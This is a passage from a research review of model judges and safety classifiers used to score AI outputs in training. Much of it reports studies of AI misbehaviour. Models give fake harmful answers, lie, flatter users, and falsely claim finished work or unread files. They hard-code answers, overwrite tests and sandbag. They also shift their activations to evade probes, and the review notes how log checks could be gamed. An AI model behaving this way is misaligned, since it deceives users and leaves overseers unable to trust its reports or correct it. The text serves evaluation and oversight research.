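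Another judge, Command-A, gave the same verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.09. Nearly all of its verdicts were the same, and the few exceptions fell on different answers in different languages. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which verdicts missed harm and which were false alarms.

The review *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) finds consistently low reliability where a task needs domain expertise, and calls for a way to send such cases to people. Another review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), warns that when a model judges another model's medical text, their errors can reinforce each other. In a reward pipeline, this would happen if the policy model recommended a wrong dose and the judge, sharing the error, rated it safe.

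Better instructions may help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a paper on users showing signs of psychosis, discusses an earlier study in which model judges agreed very little with people about mental-health responses. The paper suggests that the earlier study's criteria were too broad and not tailored to any condition. A developer could give the judge a short list of facts that a specialist expects in each answer.

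To measure how often the judge misses errors that take expertise to spot, a specialist can take 50 good answers and introduce one dangerous error into a copy of each, such as a missing warning or a wrong unit. The share of altered copies that the judge flags is its recall, and the share of originals it flags is its false-alarm rate. None of these studies measured a general judge's recall on dangerous chemistry or biology, where experts are scarce and a miss could be very serious.

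### Harm spread over turns or tool calls

Suppose an agent looks up a customer's address, drafts an email containing it, and sends the email to someone outside the company. Looking up addresses and sending email are both routine, so a judge that sees one step at a time can't catch the privacy breach. Even with the full record, a judge has to connect facts that may be thousands of words apart.

According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), safety research has mostly scored individual exchanges and hasn't modelled how risk builds up across them. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) looks at whole conversations and reports that Llama 3.1 8B, without a monitor, produced harmful completions in 86% of malicious ones. TrajSafe, a monitor designed to follow a conversation's direction, reduced this to 10% and raised over-refusal only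 from about 9% to 12%.

In a prompt-only setting, gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety reasoning model further trained to apply whatever written policy it receives, reduced harm less than TrajSafe but more than the other alternatives. Over-refusal rose to 55%. The results suggest that following the conversation can reduce both missed harm and false alarms. But they measure what users would receive from a model and monitor combined, so they don't show either monitor's recall.

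There is even less evidence on tool calls. Agarwal and colleagues used a judge that read full records of what agents did, but they measured how the trained agents behaved, not how many unsafe records the judge missed. None of these studies measured a general judge's recall on harm spread over several turns or tool calls.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a test that a developer can adapt. One model plays a user who pushes towards a particular harm, while the model under test plays a companion and isn't told about the test. The researchers generated 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (1, 3, 5 and 7 turns). A judge then labelled each dialogue and cited the turns that contained harm. This measures the companion's safety, but if the judge missed more harm in long dialogues, those dialogues would look safer than they were.

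To test how conversation length affects the judge, people can label a sample of conversations at each length and compare the judge's recall across lengths. A developer should also place a known violation among harmless turns. If the judge catches the violation alone but misses it in a long conversation, length is the problem. If it catches the violation in both cases but still misses harm that builds up gradually, it is failing to connect the steps. Having it list the facts and actions so far before giving a verdict may then help.

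### Harm in less-used languages

Models have less text to learn from in some languages, so a judge may not know local slang or recognise an indirect threat. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), GPT-5 judged responses from models that read images and text, and agreed with people on an average of 93% of verdicts across ten languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts in 12 South Asian languages matched those of bilingual reviewers fairly well (Cohen's kappa of about 0.64), but there was still considerable disagreement.

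High agreement, like high accuracy, can hide missed harm when most responses are harmless. The totals in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) can also hide it. GPT-4o called 150 of 300 responses unsafe, and people called 136 unsafe. GPT-4o therefore raised at least 14 false alarms, but the totals don't show how many harmful responses it missed, because further false alarms could have offset the misses.

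In the same paper, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 both judged Llama 3 8B's answers in ten languages, and could mark an answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Neither marked any English answer invalid. In Swahili, GPT-4o marked 94 of 311 answers invalid and Claude marked 71 of 315. The rates were even higher in Javanese. Since both judges did this, many of the answers in these languages were probably incoherent.

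A pipeline needs a rule for scoring such answers. If it drops them, nobody may notice that a large share of the Swahili data contributes nothing to training. If it counts them as safe, a reward based only on safety will favour gibberish.

Several national AI safety institutes and other government bodies compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages. Their paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026), concludes that the judge was promising as a baseline but that people still had to check subtle cases and mixed signals. In Malay, Telugu, Kiswahili and some other languages, for example, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The findings are tentative because most languages had few annotators.

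A judge that works well in one language may not be the best choice for another. Alloula and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge in Korean but only seventh in Japanese. Some researchers don't check this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a study that compared GPT-4's rankings only with its own repeated rankings, and just 8% of the top-ranked responses kept their rank in all five runs.

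A developer can test whether language affects the judge's recall by having it score the same harmful responses in English and in translation, after a native speaker has confirmed that the translations are still harmful. A drop in recall would then come from the language rather than the content. Translations won't contain much local slang, though, so the test also needs responses that native speakers wrote or collected.

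### Juries of judges

Having several judges vote can reduce misses, and it works well when they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful responses and falsely flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses about 10% and falsely flags less than 1%. Shared mistakes reduce the gain, as they do with repeated runs of one judge.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three juries. One contained the larger model from each family, another contained the smaller ones, and the last contained three models chosen partly for their opposing biases. For example, Llama 3 70B tended to favour the first response, while Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second. This balanced jury was much steadier than most single judges, but apologies and response order still influenced it. All three juries agreed with people 70% or 71% of the time, about the same as the best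 single judge.

Other results are more encouraging. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a jury of three open models agreed with people about 94% of the time on a sample with 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. But if the researchers used the jury's verdicts to pick those groups, the 94% doesn't show what share of harmful responses the jury catches. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* cites a medical study in which a three-model jury exceeded the level of agreement between clinicians.

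A vote can also discard the one correct verdict. On the regulated advice described above, a majority would usually have overruled Claude Haiku 4.5. That removes false alarms if the content policy allows general financial advice, but it misses harmful responses if the policy forbids such advice. Counting a response as harmful whenever any judge flags it would catch those responses, but it would also keep every judge's false alarms.

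Juries are expensive during training, too. A run with 76,800 responses, like those of Lee and colleagues, would need 230,400 verdicts from three judges. Before adding judges, a developer can test each candidate on the harmful responses that the first judge missed in testing. A candidate that catches few of them adds little, even if its overall recall is high.

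## Deceptive outputs and the limits of judging text alone

A judge can recognize a threatening letter as harmful from the text alone. But the sentence "I ran all the tests and they passed" reads the same whether the agent ran the tests or skipped them, so the judge has to compare it with something outside the sentence to determine whether it is true.

To detect deception, a judge may need facts that aren't in the text, and those facts depend on the kind of deception. A false claim of finished work conflicts with what the model did. A lie conflicts with what the model believes, insofar as a model has beliefs. Flattery departs from what the model would have said if the user hadn't offered an opinion. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, call failures like these "relational". Neither clearer instructions nor a jury of judges reading the same text can supply the missing facts.

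### Answers that only sound harmful

A model can also deceive someone who asks for help with something dangerous. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a test of more than 80 models on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. No reply to such a request can be helpful, honest and harmless at once, so the researchers told each model to choose which value to give up. It could give up honesty by writing a fake answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by complying. The prompt included an example of each choice, and the model reasoned about the options, named its choice and then answered.

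Many models gave fake answers. QwQ-32B, for example, explained how to make chemicals that don't exist. In the Gemini family, faking became more common with size and with each generation, but Grok 3 mini faked more than the larger Grok 3, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did it. Across 41 models, the correlation between capability and faking was weak (r = 0.21) and could easily be due to chance. The researchers had offered faking as an option, so these results don't show how often models would do it unprompted.

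A second experiment measured how convincing the fakes were. The researchers instructed each model to write something that looked harmful but was deliberately flawed, removed the refusals, and gave the rest to eight judges. Six were existing safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard and Llama Guard. The other two used GPT-5-mini as a general judge, one with the instructions from JailbreakBench and the other with those from StrongREJECT.

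The fake harmful answers fooled all eight judges. The judges rated the fakes as more harmful when they were written by models that ranked higher in LLM Arena's user votes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes fooled every judge. StrongREJECT's instructions are meant to separate a model's willingness to help from the accuracy of its answer, but they didn't help GPT-5-mini spot the fakes. The original Llama Guard did best. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to miss real harm, so it probably wasn't any better at recognising fakes.

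The judges' errors were false alarms if the fakes really were harmless. The researchers' main evidence that they were is that readings of the models' internal activations, described below, showed deception. But a model can intend to mislead and still include some accurate steps. A developer might also want a judge to flag the fakes even if they are harmless, as the human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* would have done.

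### What a reward built on that verdict would teach

The researchers didn't train a model on these verdicts, so what follows is inference. Suppose the policy model gives four answers to the question about stealing keyless cars, and the reward is the helpfulness score h multiplied by the safety score. The helpfulness scorer can't detect a convincing fake either, so it gives the fake 0.9. The table shows each reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

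| Answer | h | Judge flags the fake | Judge passes the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 0.2 (0.00) | 0.2 (−0.64) |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.6 (1.63) | 0.6 (0.50) |
| Convincing fake | 0.9 | 0 (−0.82) | 0.9 (1.36) |
| Genuine instructions | 0.9 | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−1.22) |

If the judge flags the fake as dangerous, it is mistaken, but training still favours the safe partial answer over the fake, which pushes the model towards honesty. If the judge instead recognised the fake as harmless and passed it, the fake would earn the highest reward of the four answers. The model would then learn to lie to users whose requests looked suspicious, including some locksmiths and worried car owners. It therefore makes sense to keep penalising fakes, but to record them as dishonest rather than dangerous.

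The false alarm does more damage when the policy model stops refusing. If all the sampled answers are either fakes or genuine instructions, they all get a safety score of 0, so the product is also 0 for each and the reward doesn't favor the harmless ones. Under a weighted sum, the helpfulness score would determine the ranking and could easily put genuine instructions above a clumsy fake. The judge would also make evaluation results misleading, because a model that always faked would look as dangerous as one that always complied.

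### Lies and flattery

The opposite error is to pass a response that looks fine but deceives the user. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lies from ordinary mistakes. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. A model that states a false claim it believes is inaccurate but honest.

To test for lies, the researchers put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for an organisation with something to hide. They then ask it neutrally about the same fact three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief and record that it has none if the answers conflict.

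Asking a judge directly whether the statement matched the belief proved unreliable. Ren and colleagues instead had the judge extract what each text claimed, and used a program to compare the claims. On 150 examples, the results agreed with manual labels 86.4% of the time, even though the judge was given the belief and only had to extract claims.

Guo and colleagues tested Jev, the commercial judge that returns only probabilities, on ten kinds of alignment failure. They asked it a generic question about each response, such as whether the response showed sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user). Jev's median AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.949 on the deception tests and 0.726 on the sycophancy tests.

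The figure for deception probably overstates what Jev can detect from text. Three of the four deception tests came from MASK, where Jev's input included the model's answers about what it believed. On the fourth, DeceptionBench, Jev still scored a high 0.926 from the prompt and response alone, and 0.976 when it was also given the model's deceptive goal. But GPT-4o labelled all four tests, and the researchers didn't check its labels against human labels, so Jev may partly be reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes. The responses also came from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and a more capable model might lie more convincingly.

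The sycophancy results show that giving the judge a missing fact helps only if it is the right fact. In one test, where a user suggests an answer and the model may go along with it, Jev's AUROC was 0.540. Giving Jev the true answer raised this to 0.941. But the test's labels marked wrong answers, whether or not the user's suggestion had caused them. When the researchers relabelled the responses by whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion, giving Jev the true answer lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288. Only 15 of the 150 responses had moved, so these last two figures are imprecise.

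To detect this kind of flattery, a judge would need the model's answer to the same question asked without the user's opinion. A developer can get that answer by deleting the opinion from the prompt and sampling again.

Some judges agree well with people about deception. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model judge flagged 89% of the responses that most human annotators called deceptive, and 94% of its flags were correct by the same standard. These figures exclude responses that people found unclear. They also measure agreement with people's impressions, and according to the paper, these responses have no ground-truth label for deception.

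### False claims of completed work

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that it has processed a refund, but the airline's database contains no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. He examined 9,876 records of agents handling customer-service tasks. For each record, a program had compared the final state of the system with the correct one. The agents failed 1,730 tasks and claimed to have succeeded in 616 (36%) of them.

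Five general judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to distinguish these false successes from real ones. Their AUROC did not exceed 0.64 under any of the five main prompts, and many results were close to 0.5. Giving a judge the full task specification hardly helped, presumably because it still couldn't see whether the database had changed as required.

Confident language also misled the judges. Among agents that had failed, the judges rated those that admitted it as more likely to have failed than those that claimed success. A reward based on these verdicts would probably teach the policy model to claim success when it fails, because admitting failure would earn a lower reward.

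Advani's comparison at a fixed flagging rate makes the judges look worse than they were. When each method could flag 10% of records, the best judge found 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier trained on word patterns found 72%. But nearly half the records in the judge's test were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 21% of them. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up only about 7% of the classifier's test, so a perfect classifier could have found them all. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, and by that measure the classifier's lead was smaller but still substantial (0.83 against 0.64).

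The judges also scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, a second set of tasks, where they had to say whether the agent had completed the task. Every record was a failure, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the judges detect false claims.

### Cheating in code

A coding agent can make a test pass by writing the expected answer into the program, then report that it has solved the problem. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model judge was highly effective at catching clear cases of this. Extra tests that the agent hadn't seen caught few additional cases.

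Judges did much worse on a more varied set. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) covers 54 kinds of reward hacking in 517 records checked by people. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it read one record at a time. Judges had more trouble with hacks that required understanding the context than with those evident from the code itself, which may explain why they did so much better on clear cases.

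GPT-5.2's detection rate rose to 63% when it compared several records, perhaps because honest solutions show what normal work looks like. A GRPO pipeline already has several responses to each prompt, so a developer could show the judge the whole group. This would help less if most of the group cheated, since the mix of honest and cheating records also affected detection. Neither paper's result covers a model that plants a subtle bug and tries to hide it from a reviewer.

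### Deliberate underperformance

A model may give a poor answer because it can't do better or because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. The text may be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, a judge also needs a measure of the model's ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could identify models that deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". One team, working with the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' activations. It identified one sandbagger, missed the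 other and wrongly classified all three normal models as sandbaggers.

The sandbagging models that were hardest to detect had learned to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, so their transcripts looked like that model's work. The investigators were people with several tools rather than a model judge, and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, a judge that could only read transcripts would have had less evidence than these investigators did.

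Training the models was a better way to detect sandbagging than reading their outputs. After training on one correct demonstration of a test question, every sandbagging model recovered its full performance on that test. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. The researchers also warn that their password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal.

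A developer who only wants a capable model cares more about removing the underperformance than proving it was deliberate. A safety judge is unlikely to help with either, because a deliberately weak answer to a harmless question is usually safe.

### Reference answers and stated beliefs

A reference answer helps a judge check facts, but rewarding a model for matching it teaches accuracy rather than honesty, since a lie and an honest mistake get the same penalty. The MASK results suggest that greater accuracy doesn't make models more honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

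Asking the model about its beliefs, as MASK does, comes closer to measuring honesty. This works in an evaluation because the model gains nothing by changing its neutral answers. If the reward depended on the two answers agreeing, the model could earn it by telling the same falsehood both times. This is also an inference, since MASK didn't train a model on the comparison. A developer could reduce the risk by also scoring the neutral answers for accuracy, at least for facts that have a reference answer.

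### Running the code and reading the logs

Running a program or checking a database gives evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, but the policy model may learn to interfere with the check. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a reward for passing tests. The model learned to overwrite the tests instead of solving the problems, without any prompt or earlier training that encouraged it. Tests used in a reward should therefore run somewhere the policy model can't change them.

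Action logs can show whether an agent did the work it describes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. Each set fitted in the model's context window, so the task was feasible. A program read the log of tool calls and listed the files whose content had reached the agent. Claude Opus 4.8, the judge, then compared the agent's report with that list.

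| Model | Reviews with unread files | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. In about 80% of these, the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

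*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as a mismatch between two yes-or-no judgements: whether the agent reports that the task is complete, and whether the log of its work shows that it is. Because a program makes the second judgement from the log, the judge only has to interpret the report, which is a much easier task.

Other checks need more evidence. For agents working on machine-learning tasks, *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives its judges the files each agent read and wrote, the agent's code, written results and calls to the scoring program, and recomputed scores. The judges can then check whether an improvement was genuine instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

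A policy model can also learn to game the log during training. Smyth and colleagues count a file as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent. That lenient test is suitable for an evaluation, but a policy model rewarded on it could learn to print one unique line from every file and claim a full review. Planting defects deep in the files and checking whether the agent reports them would make this harder. The logs also have to include any work the agent hands to other agents, or the judge will wrongly treat that work as not done.

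### Probes on activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, the researchers trained probes on pairs of examples in which a model presented the same fact once honestly and once dishonestly. On three open models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake answers to harmful requests and at most 4.8% of ordinary answers to harmless ones.

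The probes in that comparison could have been reacting to the harmful subject rather than the dishonesty. Another test therefore used mathematics problems rewritten to have harmful themes, where it was possible to check whether an answer was deliberately wrong. The probes' F1 score was 0.96 for QwQ-32B, 0.80 for Nemotron-32B and 0.73 for Qwen3-32B, but only 0.08 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. These scores come from each model's best-performing layer, so they may be slightly too high. In a separate test, a probe classified 96% of the fake answers as deceptive but classified genuinely harmful answers as honest, a distinction the eight judges had failed to make.

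GPT-5 did about as well as the probes on the mathematics problems when it could read the models' chain of thought. The probes gave no useful signal on models whose chain of thought didn't reflect their actual reasoning, so they may fail when a developer most needs an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

A probe that ranks responses well can still miss many deceptive ones at a practical threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by agents. When the researchers set the probe to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even at the 2% setting, an honest agent that took 20 turns would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

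The records this probe judged came from Gemini, but the researchers got the activations by replaying those records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the record of what Gemini wrote and did, as a text judge would, and had no access to Gemini's internal representations.

Training against a probe can make it less reliable. When Wong and colleagues penalised responses that a probe flagged as cheating, the policy model still learned to cheat in most runs. It first exploited cases the probe already missed. Later, its activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kinds of text. This happened even though the probe affected training only through the reward.

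A probe trained on examples of cheating from the same programming environment suppressed cheating much better. But in new runs with the training data in a different order, the model's activations still shifted away from the probe, by about as much as they had with the weaker one. A developer who saw only the low rate of cheating could conclude that the probe still worked. It is safer to keep at least one probe out of the reward and use it only for monitoring, as with the separate monitor for the chain of thought.

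## Choosing between a general judge and a dedicated safety classifier

A developer with a content policy and some human labels still has to decide whether to test a general judge or a dedicated classifier. A newer type, the policy-reading safety model, falls between the two. It is a reasoning model further trained to apply whatever written policy it is given.

### How developers build each type

With a general judge, the developer prompts the model with a policy, such as the earlier rule that allows general explanations of car theft but forbids usable steps, and asks for a verdict. The model has no specific training in judging safety.

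A policy-reading safety model gets the same rule and the same response, but its maker has trained it for the task. The main example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, 20b and 120b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. The aim was to teach it to apply policies in general, so a developer can change the rule about cars without retraining the model.

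The model also writes out its reasoning, which can show the developer which rule it relied on. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

A dedicated classifier is usually trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, without being given the policy itself. It learns what the unsafe examples have in common. To teach it the rule about cars, a developer would need many general explanations labelled safe and many sets of usable steps labelled unsafe.

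A developer can avoid that work by using a ready-made classifier, but it comes with its maker's definition of harm. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes several. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe, and names any categories of harm that apply. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also reads images. WildGuard, with 7 billion, judges separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, so it can also help measure over-refusal. Other examples are Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

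The two types overlap somewhat. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, a dedicated classifier, can work with a configurable list of harms, so a developer can change some of its rules through the prompt. But it was trained on examples labelled under its maker's rules, so it may not follow a very different list.

### Which type is more accurate

Gao compared a dedicated classifier with three general judges on 596 responses, each labelled by a majority vote of three people. We infer from the published figures that about 270 of the responses were harmful, and we can use that count to work out how often each judge flagged a harmless response.

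| Judge | Type | Precision | Recall | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Dedicated | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | General | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | General | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% |

The classifier caught nearly all the harmful responses, while the general judges missed between 35% and 94% of them. Qwen2.5-3B judged 57% of the responses correctly, compared with 55% for a judge that passed everything. Gao concludes that researchers should prefer a dedicated classifier for scoring.

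However, the 596 responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate this classifier. That probably helped the classifier, because the labels follow HarmBench's definition of a harmful response, which the classifier had been trained to reproduce, and its developers may have used the set to decide which version to release. The general judges had only a short prompt, which Gao didn't tune. They were also small models from 2024, with at most 7 billion parameters compared with the classifier's 13 billion.

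The same classifier did little better than guessing on the hard sample in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so we shouldn't expect a recall of 97% on a new policy model's responses. Gao's results are good evidence against using a small general model with an untested prompt, but they aren't much evidence for or against using a large one with a careful prompt.

Gao also found that each type was vulnerable to a different kind of manipulation, so a type that resists the attacks that work on the other is not necessarily safe.

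*SafeSearch* reports a contrary result. It compared three judges with hand labels on 192 prompt-response pairs, 64 from each of three sets of harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 matched the hand labels on 78.1% of the pairs, compared with 89.1% for the general open model GPT-OSS-20B and 94.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The gap between Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-20B is 21 responses, which is more than we would expect from chance. Different policies probably don't explain it either, since the prompt for the general judges listed nearly the same harms as Llama Guard 4's categories. But the researchers report only accuracy, so we don't know which judge missed more harm. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, which would have raised the general judges' recall but also caused more false alarms.

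### How the better judge changed the result

*SafeSearch* also shows why a few points of accuracy can matter in a reward. It trained a search agent with GPT-OSS-20B as the safety judge, then used both GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4 to grade agents on WildTeaming, a set of adversarial prompts.

| Agent | Harmful, according to GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.9% | 91.2% |
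| After *SafeSearch* training | 1.9% | 15.7% |

Both judges found a large improvement, so the training worked. But if Claude's verdicts were right, GPT-OSS-20B could have caught at most 92% of the harm before training and at most 12% afterwards. This is probably because training removed the kinds of harm that GPT-OSS-20B recognised and left mostly harm it missed.

Claude disagreed with people on about 6% of the 192 pairs, and some of the 15.7% it flagged may be false alarms. Even so, a developer who relied only on the reward judge would have been much too optimistic about the remaining harm. A small difference between two judges before training can become a large one afterwards, so it makes sense to evaluate the trained model with a more accurate judge than the one in the reward, ideally one of a different type.

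### The direction of error depends on the judge, not the type

In Gao's test, the dedicated classifier raised false alarms and the general judges missed harm. A larger comparison, *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026), found almost the reverse. It tested judges on 42,899 responses from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It focused mainly on encoders, which are small networks that read a whole text at once and output a label. Most other judges are decoders, which process text from left to right and generate an answer one token at a time, as a chatbot does.

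The researchers fine-tuned two encoders from the Ettin family, with 150 million and 400 million parameters. For the general judges, they used instructions from existing safety benchmarks or wrote their own.

| Judge | Type | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AILuminate instructions | General | 0.743 | 0.792 | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SorryBench instructions | General | 0.585 | 0.888 | 7.3% |
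| Claude Haiku 4.5, "Claude Judge" instructions | General | 0.190 | 0.994 | 25.1% |
| Ettin-150M | Dedicated (encoder) | 0.519 | 0.578 | 4.8% |
| Ettin-400M | Dedicated (encoder) | 0.304 | 0.854 | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Dedicated (decoder) | 0.440 | 0.342 | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Dedicated (decoder) | 0.236 | 0.447 | 9.1% |

Here the Llama Guard models missed more than half of the harmful responses, while Claude Haiku 4.5 missed almost none but flagged a quarter of all responses. The smaller encoder balanced precision and recall better than either Llama Guard model, though it is roughly 50 to 80 times smaller.

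These accuracy figures are weak evidence because of the labels. Jeon and colleagues took the labels from the two safety benchmarks that supplied the prompts, and say the labels describe the prompts rather than the responses. A judge that correctly passed a refusal could therefore be counted as having missed harm. The published rates also imply that only about 5% of the examples were labeled harmful, which is surprisingly low if the labels describe prompts from safety benchmarks. And the most accurate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used the instructions of AILuminate, one of the two benchmarks.

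But two general judges flagged 5% and 25% of the same responses, a difference that comes from the models and their instructions, not the labels. Together with Gao's results, this suggests that a developer can't predict from a judge's type whether it will miss harm or flag harmless responses. Instructions and thresholds can make either type more prone to either error, so the developer has to measure both for the particular judge.

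### What happens when the policy changes

When the policy changes, developers have to relabel examples and retrain a dedicated classifier. If they use a general or policy-reading judge, they can edit the policy text instead, but this helps only if the judge follows the edit.

OpenAI tested this ability by giving each model several policies at once and crediting it for a text only if its verdicts under all of them were correct. OpenAI also tested the models on its own public moderation dataset from 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public dataset of users' messages to an open chatbot.

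| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy, because a text counts as correct only if the model is right about every policy. If each text came with five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't convert the scores to per-policy accuracy exactly.

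The most informative comparison is between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-120b, the model it was made from. The extra training raised the score by about 14 percentage points, which is strong evidence that practice at applying policies helps. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b beat GPT-5 Thinking by only 3 points, and OpenAI doesn't say how many texts it tested, so that lead could be due to chance. But even equal accuracy would be useful, because gpt-oss-safeguard is much smaller and developers can run it on their own machines.

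The models scored similarly on the two public sets. GPT-5 Thinking was 3 points below gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on one and about 2 points above it on the other. These sets mostly test familiar kinds of harm, which a judge may need little help from a written policy to recognize.

A policy-reading model might still ignore a rule that conflicts with its training. OpenAI's test may not reveal this problem, because the company's internal policies presumably fit ordinary ideas of harm fairly well. Alloula and colleagues included safety-trained judges in their steerability test, so the rule-reversal check described earlier is worth doing even with a model advertised as following any policy.

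OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard mainly when a harm is new or changing, when a subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train one, or when good labels with explanations matter more than speed. It says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, especially on complex risks. OpenAI gives no figures, and neither of its tests included such a classifier. The claim still deserves some weight because a company has little reason to understate its own product's performance.

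### What a classifier's training data can add

Besides testing companion chatbots, *CompanionSafe* trained a dedicated classifier called CompanionGuard. It reads a dialogue and labels the chatbot's latest message as safe or as one of 13 categories of harm, including manipulation, control and disregard for the user.

The researchers built the classifier's training data with a general judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which read each test dialogue and cited the turns responsible for any harm it found. They then cut each flagged dialogue just before the first harmful message to make a safe example, and just after it to make an unsafe one. Because the two examples are otherwise identical, the classifier has to learn from the harmful message instead of the topic of the conversation.

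CompanionGuard scored 68.3 on macro-F1, the average F1 score across categories, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 37.4 with a matching policy. Part of this gap may be because CompanionGuard learned how these researchers separate 13 overlapping categories, so its advantage could be smaller for a reward that needs only a safe or unsafe verdict.

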